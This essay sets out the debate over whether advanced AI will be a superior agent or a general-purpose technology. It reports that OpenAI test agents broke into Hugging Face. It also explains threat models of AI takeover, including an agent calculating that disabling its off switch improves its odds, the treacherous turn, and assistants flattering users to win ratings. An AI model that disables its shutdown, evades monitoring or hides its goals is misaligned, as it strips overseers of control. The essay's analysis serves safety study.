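# Whether advanced AI is a superior agent or a transformative general-purpose technology

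## The two views and the questions that divide them

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to transform the world disagree about whether it will be a superior agent or a general-purpose technology. On the first view, advanced AI will pursue its own goals and exceed humans in the abilities that confer control. On the second, it will matter as much as electricity did, but people and organisations will continue to direct it, as they do other technologies. A related dispute is whether one country's lead in AI could let it dominate the rest.

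People can interpret the same event very differently, as a recent mathematical result shows. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), independent mathematicians ran several checking programs over the code and confirmed the next day that every step was valid. Few people had expected a proof so soon, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only weeks before.

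Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" in a post reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Such uranium is below weapons grade, but the same production line might soon reach it. He reasoned that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything one can test, including building AI.

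Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, saw Claude as a tool in skilled hands. In a news report that Off the Kuff reproduced in *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he said that Alpöge seemed to have played a central role in choosing which ideas Claude should explore, and he spoke of "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge's own account partly supports each view. He wrote that he steered the work towards a setting where two quite different ideas could combine, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand.

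The goal, though, was Alpöge's. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI agent that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. The real proof required the mathematical ability in that story but none of the runaway behaviour.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, nevertheless drew most of the superior-agent view from it. According to *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* (Hindustan Times, 2026), Wang thinks AI has now exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field and will soon automate its own improvement. He finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than people.

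The best-known statement of the technology view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and they object to both hopeful and grim visions of the future that treat it like a separate species.

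### What the terms mean

Economists have a definition for technologies of electricity's kind. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, gave three criteria:

- **Pervasiveness.** The technology performs some generic function that many sectors can use. Steam engines and later electric motors supplied continuous rotary motion; computer chips supply binary logic.
- **Potential for improvement.** The function keeps getting cheaper or better, and as it does, further sectors find it worth adopting.
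- **Innovational complementarities.** An advance in the technology makes research in the sectors that use it more productive, and their inventions make it more worthwhile to improve the technology.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account of the electric motor shows why the last criterion matters. Electric motors provided less than 5% of installed horsepower in American manufacturing at the start of the twentieth century and over 80% by 1930. Besides providing cheaper power, small electric motors let owners reorganise the whole plant. A steam-driven factory had to group its machines around the belts and shafts that ran from the engine, but a machine with its own motor could go wherever suited the work. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also expected such gains to come slowly. The makers of the technology and its users each capture only part of the value they create for the other, and neither can easily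 foresee what the other will invent, so ordinary market dealings produce "too little, too late" innovation on both sides.

None of the criteria for a general-purpose technology concerns goals or control. An AI that pursued its own ends could still work in every industry, improve each year and lead to inventions elsewhere, which would make it both a general-purpose technology and a superior agent. The technology view therefore also depends on the claim that people will stay in charge.

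An agent, in the broad sense, is a system that chooses actions to bring about an outcome and changes course when circumstances change. AI companies use the word for any model that carries out a long task with software tools, and such agents are already common. The superior-agent view also requires the system to have goals that persist when the people responsible for it want something else. Its defenders often rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.

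Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks. Some writers set a higher threshold, the combined intelligence of humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor think the concept is incoherent as people usually frame it. Even if it is coherent, a great proof in number theory would not show that an AI is superintelligent, because the proof comes from only one field.

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological or other lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The richest and best-armed country on Earth could still fall well short of it.

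### Goals, pace and power

Arguments about AI often conflate whether it has goals of its own, how fast it changes the world, and who gains power from it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

The dispute about goals became practical in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that two decades ago sceptics said they would panic only when AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved the great problems of mathematics. He thinks those signs have now appeared. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to the vocabulary of "rogue" agents. They argue that it obscures how such systems work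 and draws investigators away from the environment OpenAI designed and the decisions its managers made. A United States Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries, so the choice of words could affect who is blamed.

The two positions are partly compatible, because a company can be fully responsible for an agent whose aims it failed to set properly. Whether a system is a superior agent or a badly managed tool depends on where its aim came from and whether that aim would have persisted under different instructions.

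The pace of change depends partly on how far skill in one field carries over to others. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compares AI that excels at mathematics and coding to a nation that trains its people mainly in mathematics and tries to live by selling mathematical advice. There would be little demand for that advice, and the training would help other professions only slightly. He therefore doubts that even large and accelerating gains confined to those two subjects would change society much in the near term. Yudkowsky's uranium comparison assumes the opposite, because AI could get better at AI research and so produce better AI researchers, a loop known as recursive self-improvement.

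Narayanan (2026) accepts that such a loop would matter. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers in July 2026, he defended the normal-technology framework as correct unless and until some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as his example. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. His concession is about the speed of change, which is a separate question from human control. If companies chose the aims of every round of the loop and could stop it, change might come far faster than he and Kapoor expect while their claim about human control stayed true. Conversely, an AI with stubborn goals of its own might be too weak or too closely confined to change much.

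The journalist Derek Thompson wrote in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that if the case for superintelligence is right, the first country to cross the self-improvement threshold might gain a durable advantage in global power. To do so, the country would have to keep its lead and turn it into wealth or weapons that others cannot match. This would not require AI with goals of its own, which would threaten the country's control over that advantage.

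### Three doctrines

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts experts' public statements into three groups, mostly by what the experts assume about the pace of AI development and control over it.

Holders of the **dominance doctrine** expect superintelligence soon, some of them between 2026 and 2029, and expect its operators to keep control of it. Once AI does most AI research, they argue, the skill of human researchers no longer limits progress, and AI may also ease shortages of chips and energy by designing better hardware. The leader then improves faster than its rivals, and a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. Next, the leader turns its AI to military research, which could produce defences that stop nuclear missiles, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and large swarms of drones. At some point it can disarm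 every opponent with few resources and little risk. Amadori and colleagues point out that this victory has a weakness, because whoever controlled the system could also overthrow the government that had paid for it.

Holders of the **extinction doctrine** think developers will build superintelligence before anyone has solved the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI act in accordance with its operators' goals. They argue that a system much better than humans at planning would outmanoeuvre any attempt to restrain it. Most goals would require energy, computing power and materials, which the system would eventually take from human use. Some expect a sudden takeover, while others expect governments and companies to hand decisions to AI gradually, because those that keep humans involved would fall behind their competitors.

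Holders of the **replacement doctrine** expect AI to do many or most of the tasks that people now do, faster and more cheaply. They expect the economic and political order to survive, with separate states, none of which overpowers all the others. Most expect slower progress, and many think human-level AI needs scientific breakthroughs whose timing nobody can predict. Their main worries include unemployment, concentrated wealth, fake media, and decisions for which no human is accountable, but not loss of control over AI.

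Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, fit this last group awkwardly, since both predict dramatic progress within a few years. Amadori and colleagues place them there because of particular essays in which AI automates most jobs and speeds up science without completely upending the present economic and geopolitical order. They also cite Amodei's writing on export controls in their account of dominance, and list his estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe under extinction. They acknowledge that many experts hedge in this way.

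The case of Altman and Amodei also shows that the replacement doctrine doesn't require slow progress. A person can expect very capable AI next year and still expect courts, markets and borders to persist. *Three main views on the future of AI*, a short summary of the fuller paper, obscures this by defining the doctrine by the assumption that AI development will soon plateau. The fuller paper's definition is better.

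Amadori and Andrea Miotti work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and Eva Behrens and Gabriel Alfour work at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Their work puts them close to the extinction doctrine they describe. Their replacement category looks more like a group of leftover views, since they describe it largely by outcomes its members do not expect and concede that it is the most varied of the three.

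### Four combinations

Amadori and colleagues connect world dominance to superintelligence, and they define the replacement doctrine so that nobody who holds it expects one actor to prevail over all others. Yet a lead in an ordinary technology, one with no goals and no superhuman mind, might also let a state dominate. Someone who expects that fits none of the three doctrines. Treating the nature of AI and the distribution of power as separate questions accommodates this view.

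| | One state dominates | No state dominates |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is a superior agent** | A state builds superintelligence first and manages to align its goals with the state's own. Defender: Leopold Aschenbrenner | AI escapes the control of every state, including the one that built it. Defender: Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| **AI is a technology that people direct** | A state's lead in AI gives it wealth or weapons that the others cannot match. Defenders: RAND researchers, as a possibility; Hanson, as a conditional risk | AI spreads through many countries, and existing institutions adapt. Defenders: Narayanan and Kapoor |

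Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is one of the few people Amadori and colleagues find easy to classify. His position belongs in the top row because he expects a system that could plan and act beyond human ability. The state in his scenario wins only if the system's goals match the state's. Otherwise, the outcome falls in the next cell to the right, which also includes milder futures, such as several states with superintelligent systems that hold one another in check.

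The bottom-left combination gets less attention in arguments about superintelligence, and its defenders qualify it. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use the term decisive economic advantage for a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower cannot restore the balance. Hanson, who is sceptical about sudden superintelligence, grants that a single AI far ahead of the rest in military and security coding could destabilise the balance of power. He thinks the danger is much smaller if many firms sell similar abilities to most customers. In his argument, the outcome depends on how widely the ability spreads rather than on AI having a will of its own.

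### What would count as evidence

Evidence about an AI's goals has to come from situations in which its behaviour can differ from its instructions. Researchers can create such situations in controlled tests by giving a model an aim and then an order that conflicts with it. Incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are another source, though researchers must also find out what the developers had asked for and which barriers they had left open. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence about goals, since either an obedient tool or a scheming agent could produce it.

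Two kinds of evidence bear on the pace of change, and they can diverge for years. The first is what models can do and how much they speed up AI research. The second is how many firms use them, for what, and how that use affects output and jobs. Electric motors were on sale long before factories were rebuilt around them, so impressive models alongside ordinary growth figures are consistent with either a slow transformation or the early part of a fast one.

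Whether a lead brings dominance depends on facts about states as well as AI systems. History can show what earlier technological leads allowed their holders to do, and economic models can show when a lead widens and when followers catch up. Military analysis can help assess whether any AI could prevent a nuclear-armed rival from striking back. The size of current national leads and the speed at which rivals copy the leader also matter, because a six-month advantage gives a government little time to use it.

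## The argument that advanced AI will be a superior agent

The superior-agent view usually starts from a comparison between species. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to humans, and that the future of gorillas now depends on what humans allow. His "gorilla problem" is whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines far more intelligent than they are.

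The AI researcher Richard Ngo set out the reasoning as a list of claims in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He called it the second species argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. People will build AI systems that far exceed humans in the abilities that gave humans control of other species.
2. These systems will be goal-directed, which means that they will pursue large-scale goals on their own initiative.
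3. Their goals will conflict with human goals.
4. Such systems would gain control of humanity's future.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think all of this would hold for any superintelligence built with methods like today's. Katja Grace found many gaps in a very similar argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She still thought the danger was a reasonable concern, but could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

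In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) reverse the burden of proof by asking how humanity could survive advanced AI. They find four main ways. Science might stall before AI becomes extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happens, powerful systems might have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that do have a reason.

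### Abilities beyond the human range

The relevant abilities are those people use to control their surroundings, such as planning, inventing, persuading and working together. Some critics, including Narayanan and Kapoor, doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more of. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replies with a parallel from a spoof paper. By the same reasoning, no machine could be larger than a human, since size might mean height, weight or volume, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. This answers the charge that the idea of superior intelligence is incoherent, but leaves open whether AI will ever surpass humans by so wide a margin.

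Some tasks leave little room for an AI to outperform people. Grace's examples are tic-tac-toe, which people already play perfectly, and weather forecasting, where chaos limits everyone. But she expects plenty of room for improvement in competitive tasks, where doing well means beating an opponent. Business, war and politics are competitive, so an AI could gain a good deal of control even if it were no better than people at many other things.

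Cappelen and colleagues think AI could also threaten humanity without superintelligence. They imagine a situation they call "supernumerosity," in which millions of AI systems, each only about as intelligent as a human, run much of the economy and many weapons.

A ban could stop all this, but Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles: people disagree about the danger, the rewards of development are large, and any country that stops alone leaves its rivals to continue. An accident might overcome the disagreement. They therefore conclude that by preventing a moderate disaster, safety work might also prevent the ban that the disaster would have provoked. They recommend preparing to use accidents, but not causing them.

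### Recursive self-improvement

AI could get far ahead of humans by taking over AI research. The loop works as follows:

1. AI systems become able to do the work of AI researchers, from proposing algorithms to running experiments and interpreting the results.
2. A company runs many copies of them on chips it already owns.
3. The copies find more efficient algorithms, so the same chips can run more copies, or more capable ones.
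4. This larger or better workforce looks for the next improvement.

Each round adds researchers, but it also uses up the easier ideas. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) expresses this balance as the return to research, *r*. Doubling research effort multiplies software efficiency (what a developer gets from a given amount of computing power) by 2^*r*. Without more chips, progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, so that each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency.

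The condition comes from the economist Charles Jones's model of economic growth. Software efficiency *A* improves at the rate *A*^(1−β) × *F*^λ, where *F* is research effort. A higher β means that new ideas become harder to find at a faster rate, and a higher λ means that adding researchers in parallel speeds up progress more. Once AI does all the research, *F* grows in proportion to *A*, so the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). That rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β, which means that the return *r*, defined as λ/β, is greater than 1.

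Suppose that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much work. Later doublings would then take the following times:

| Return to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| *r* = 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| *r* = 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

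Taken literally, the bottom row reaches infinite efficiency after about 41 months, so at least one of the model's assumptions must fail before then. Ho and Whitfill point out that the model sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded from evidence on algorithmic progress that the loop could overcome diminishing returns without additional chips. They thought that AI researchers might find ways around two further obstacles: the months it takes to train a model from scratch and the computing power that experiments need.

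Ho and Whitfill are less sure. When they measured research effort by counting published papers, their central estimates of *r* were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the range of estimates was wide and included values below 1. They also used figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, when its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training roughly tripled each year. They give computing power about two-thirds of the weight in research. With that weighting, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, which puts *r* just below 1.

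Their larger doubt is about what happens when only the AI workforce grows. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input and stays fixed, extra researchers add only to the remaining third, so every estimate of *r* shrinks by a factor of three and falls below 1. The estimates also leave out academic research that companies build on, so the true return may be higher, and the two-thirds weight is partly a guess about research budgets. Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they discover.

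More chips could keep the process going even if software alone cannot. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish the software loop from one in which AI improves chip technology and another in which it increases chip production. The loop does not have to start suddenly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually, and the AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no discontinuity, but it points out that exponential growth is continuous too. Grace replies to such arguments that technology has long helped to improve technology, so a feedback loop would support a confident prediction of disaster only if it were shown to be fast.

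### From tools to agents

A very capable system need not have goals. In his 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building advanced AI on the model of Google Maps, which works out a good route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. A much more powerful "tool AI" would calculate which action best served some aim and present it with its likely consequences and the alternatives. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the action.

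The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would push people towards agents. Requiring a person to approve every step slows a system down, so a rival who drops that requirement gains an advantage. Agency can also improve a system's thinking, because a system that chooses which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem can learn more than one that waits for instructions.

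AI companies now sell agents as well as chatbots, which bears out much of Gwern's prediction about demand. But customers are paying for systems that pursue the customers' own goals, so demand doesn't explain how an agent would acquire aims its owner did not choose. Defenders of the argument look for that explanation in training.

In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a system attempt a task many times and strengthens whatever led to success. A fixed set of habits may be enough for a short task, but a task that takes days will involve unforeseen obstacles, and the successful attempts will tend to come from systems that keep pursuing the goal, notice when a plan has failed and try another. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training for success on hard problems therefore produces systems that behave as though they want things, whether or not anyone intended this. An agent that has learned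 to persist until it finds a way around a software bug could also find a way around a restriction.

Grace answers that goal-directedness comes in degrees. Her scale runs from a thermostat, through one that also works the windows, to a system that would buy research laboratories and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Only something near the far end, which consistently takes every worthwhile opportunity to advance its goal, has the drive for control that the argument depends on. She describes a household robot that runs on a vast number of reflexes of the form "if this, then do that". It might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to keep it tidy or trying to become more single-minded.

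Some theorists expect such systems to become more consistent over time, because inconsistent preferences are costly. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears and prefers pears to apples can pay for a series of trades and end up with the original fruit. Grace doubts that trying to fix such preferences must make them consistent. If the person decides to value oranges and pears equally, the preferences are still circular. She also thinks market demand would stop short of extreme agency. If single-minded systems tend to cause damage their owners did not foresee, owners have reason to prefer more predictable ones, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules.

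Her household robot is a poor model for an agent on a long task, where reflexes are not enough, and agents have become much more common since she wrote in 2022. Her wider point still holds, though, because an agent can replan for days to fix a program without having any goals for what happens after the program works.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, accepts that superintelligent agents would be dangerous but argues that capable AI does not have to be an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities that reflect uncertainty when the evidence fits several explanations. Scientists could use the system for research, and it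 could also serve as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if that probability was too high.

Karnofsky's tool recommends the action that best serves an aim, whereas Bengio's system has no aim to serve. Gwern's argument about competition still applies to Bengio's system. A company could repeatedly ask an excellent predictor which action would most likely earn the most money, take that action and ask again, and the combination would be an agent. If Bengio's design works, developers can choose whether to build agents, but continuing to avoid them would require companies and governments to give up some of the profits and speed that agents offer.

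### Goals that nobody chose

The claim that an AI's goals would conflict with human ones rests partly on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A very intelligent system would therefore not necessarily come to value kindness. The thesis implies that an AI could have terrible goals, but it doesn't establish how likely that is.

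Yudkowsky and Soares note that developers make AI by adjusting billions of numbers until the system behaves as they want. Developers don't write a goal into the system or know how to read one out of it, and several goals can fit the same behaviour. An assistant trained on customers' ratings might come to value either helping customers or getting high ratings, and the difference would appear only when flattery earned better ratings than help. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners and use contraception.

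Grace thinks this may exaggerate how far off the results would be. Humans differ in their values, and most people can live in a future shaped by others. She argues that an AI would be no worse than a human stranger in charge if its values fell within the human range, or close enough for ordinary incentives to control its behavior. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as the dislike of boredom, could produce a future of one pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace replies that leaving the nose out of a portrait would also be a disaster, but AI trained on photographs almost never does so. Learning from many examples tends to produce small errors everywhere, and she cannot think of a slight change to human values that would be catastrophic.

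She partly concedes a weakness in the comparison with faces. Anyone can see whether a generated face has a nose, but developers infer an AI's values from its behavior. A system that understood its situation might behave well in training to pursue something else later, and its real values could then be almost anything. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether training produces systems that do this, which is a question for experiments.

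Grace suggests that AI systems with short-term goals would have little use for a plan to take over the world. Similarly, someone whose main concern is a timed chess game has no reason to spend the afternoon raising money for better chess lessons. Grace also suggests that companies have limited reason to train AI systems for goals a century away.

Cappelen and colleagues point out that an AI only has to be indifferent to people for humanity to survive. An AI absorbed in mathematics, or one that left for space, would do no harm. But they doubt that developers would accept such a system. If a laboratory built an AI that ignored people, its engineers would keep working until they had a useful one. Useful systems would serve companies and states that already compete with one another, so their designers would deliberately give them goals that conflict with some people's interests.

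### Why different goals lead to the same means

Instrumental convergence is meant to explain why an AI with a harmless-sounding goal might still compete with people. For example, an agent might have a deadline for some job, such as translating a library or designing a vaccine. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. If it keeps running, it has a 50% chance of success, or 80% with a second computer.

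| Plan | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| Start work at once | 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% |
| Get the second computer first | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% |
| Get the computer and disable the off switch | 1.0 × 0.8 = 80% |

The calculation doesn't depend on what the job is, so agents with quite different goals would rank the plans in the same order. As Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Besides survival and resources, Bostrom's list of convergent means includes better technology, greater intelligence and protection of the agent's current goals, since an agent whose goals changed would stop working towards the old ones. In Grace's example of how this creates conflict, one agent wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes could satisfy both, but the agents become rivals if energy is short.

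The table assumes that tampering with the switch carries no risk. If there were instead a 30% chance of someone catching the agent and shutting it down, the last plan would succeed only 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8), and the agent would do better to leave the switch alone. Tampering improves the agent's odds only if the chance of getting caught is below 10%. Grace makes the same objection on a larger scale. Ruling the universe might help a little with finding romance, but it would be so hard to achieve that nobody looking for love considers it. For takeover to be an AI's best plan, the AI would have to find it far easier than a person would.

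Her objection holds for as long as people can make takeover a bad choice for the agent. The same calculation could lead an agent to behave well while it is weak and stop once it is strong, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Good behavior by weaker systems would then be limited evidence of how stronger ones would behave.

In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne acknowledge that the exact strength of instrumental convergence is unsettled. They cite the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whose work indicates that some of the traditional arguments fail under standard decision theory if one assumes complete ignorance about an AI's goals. They respond by assuming more about the AI's surroundings. A system whose owners keep replacing it, take the products of its work and frustrate most of its aims has more reason to seek safety and power than an AI in general does. The danger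 would then depend partly on how people treated their systems.

### Whether such systems would gain control

Individual brainpower only partly explains how humans gained control of other species. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob has more power because he inherits the knowledge, tools and institutions of millions of other people. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the exceptional mathematician John von Neumann working on it. On this account, an AI somewhat cleverer than any person should not be able to outdo a whole society.

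What an AI could achieve would also depend on access and permission. Its owners might sell its work and keep the proceeds, and the law might bar it from owning property or voting. People would have powerful tools of their own. Grace thinks an agent's smoother access to its own abilities would matter most when events move quickly, and less for large one-off decisions, where a person has time to consult a tool.

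The comparison with Alice is weaker because AI systems can be copied. A company can run many copies of one trained model, and each starts with much of humanity's written knowledge. Grace herself guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. The relevant comparison is therefore between organised groups of AI systems and organised groups of people with AI tools. An agent's permissions can also expand, since owners who profit from it have a reason to give it more access.

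Grace's most pointed challenge is to replace "AI" with "corporation" throughout the argument. Corporations can do things no individual could, and they pursue goals that differ from humanity's, yet few people expect them to end the human race. One can answer that the humans in corporations restrain them, or that corporations are not clever or consistent enough to be that dangerous. Grace responds that the argument about AI should then state those differences openly. The most important difference seems to be the human employees. A corporation would need thousands of people to cooperate in doing something monstrous, and an organisation made of AI systems might not.

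People might still monitor powerful agents and shut down the dangerous ones. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this could work indefinitely, because every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor, a piece of monitoring code or an off switch. AI agents have already got past some barriers, as in the Hugging Face break-in. New abilities may also appear before safeguards catch up, and success would encourage developers to build something more powerful. Even small risks add up over long periods. An independent one-in-a-thousand risk each year amounts to about 95% over 3,000 years. Cappelen and colleagues consider risks over thousands of years, which makes their standard for oversight very demanding. For the same reason, their point about accumulating risk provides little evidence about the next few decades. In their replies they concede that conflict between states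 would also carry serious risks of extinction over thousands of years.

The AI Futures Project has a nearer-term objection to relying on oversight. It considers control valuable while AI is close to human level, because control buys time to find better solutions. But it compares using ordinary security measures against a much more capable adversary to using a good password against Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. An organisation facing spies that capable has to make sure its own staff are loyal, and the equivalent for AI is alignment.

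Rival AI systems might restrain one another. The philosopher Leonard Dung raised this idea, and Cappelen and colleagues accept it as a possible fifth way for humanity to survive. In a simple model, if half the systems are aligned and all of them bargain peacefully, people get about half the resources, and the outcome doesn't depend on a single system. The outlook is worse if the systems fight, if destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, or if alignment makes a system less capable. The kind of deterrence that restrains states may not protect people directly, because it requires both sides to have comparable power.

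Cappelen and colleagues also use their four original survival stories to roughly estimate the probability that humanity is destroyed. Destruction requires all four stories to fail, so they multiply the chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the risk of destruction is 6.25%. The risk is about 66% if each chance is 10%, and 0.01% if each is 90%. The method makes people state their assumptions but supplies no evidence for them, and as Dung observed, the estimated risk is too high if the list omits any survival route.

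These figures do not measure the probability of the superior-agent view. Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and the loss of meaningful human choice as failures to survive. They count AI rule as survival if it leaves people considerable freedom in their private lives, even though humans would have lost control, as the gorillas did in Russell's analogy.

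## The argument that advanced AI will be a general-purpose technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think the most important events happen after AI gains a capability, while companies turn models into products and people decide how much to let those products do. Arguments for the superior-agent view pass quickly over this stage, from what AI can do to what it will control. Benefits and harms both arise when someone deploys a system, so societies get many chances to shape them.

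Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "normal" in three senses in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, "AI as Normal Technology". They describe today's AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, with economic effects that take decades, and recommend treating it like other powerful technologies. The prediction depends partly on the recommendation, because people will keep control of AI only if they choose to. This makes the view harder to test. If people lost control, the theory might have been wrong, or people might have ignored its advice. They call their forecast a median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

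Many readers of "AI as Normal Technology" took "normal" to mean unimportant. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have signalled disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. It also separates the economic argument that better models do not remove the obstacles to adoption from the safety argument that people can control AI without first aligning it, so a reader can accept either one without the other.

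### Four stages between a model and its effects

The standard theory of how inventions spread distinguishes invention, innovation (making useful products from the invention) and diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor divide diffusion in two, which gives four stages. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference use software as the example:

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
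|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Experiments comparing people with and without the product | Reliability lags behind ability |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

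At the first stage, more research does not always speed up progress. The number of AI papers has doubled in less than two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis of over a billion citations in which new ideas had more trouble gaining attention in crowded fields. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades.

The second stage is slow because a product has to work almost every time. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and nothing catches its errors, it will complete a 20-step job correctly only about 36% of the time. Tests of knowledge can hide this gap. A model can pass the bar exam, for example, but answering exam questions is different from a lawyer's daily work.

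The need for safety slows early adoption, which slows further improvement. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic trips, which supplied better data. But that loop took more than two decades, because a crash on a real road can kill someone, so developers could expand each round only cautiously.

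The AI Futures Project replies that the real limit here is data efficiency, or how much a learner gets from each example. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so driving itself doesn't require decades of trials. AI systems that learned as efficiently as people would need far fewer trips. The group applies the same reasoning to knowledge about society. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and an efficient learner might extract a lot from them.

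This is a good reply about learning, although a teenager begins with sixteen years of experience of moving objects and other people. It is weaker where the delay comes from waiting or from the need for proof. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, however capable its designer. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven, so a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, even if they had learned to drive in an afternoon. More efficient AI could reduce these delays by choosing better drugs to test or making simulations that regulators trust, but it would not remove them.

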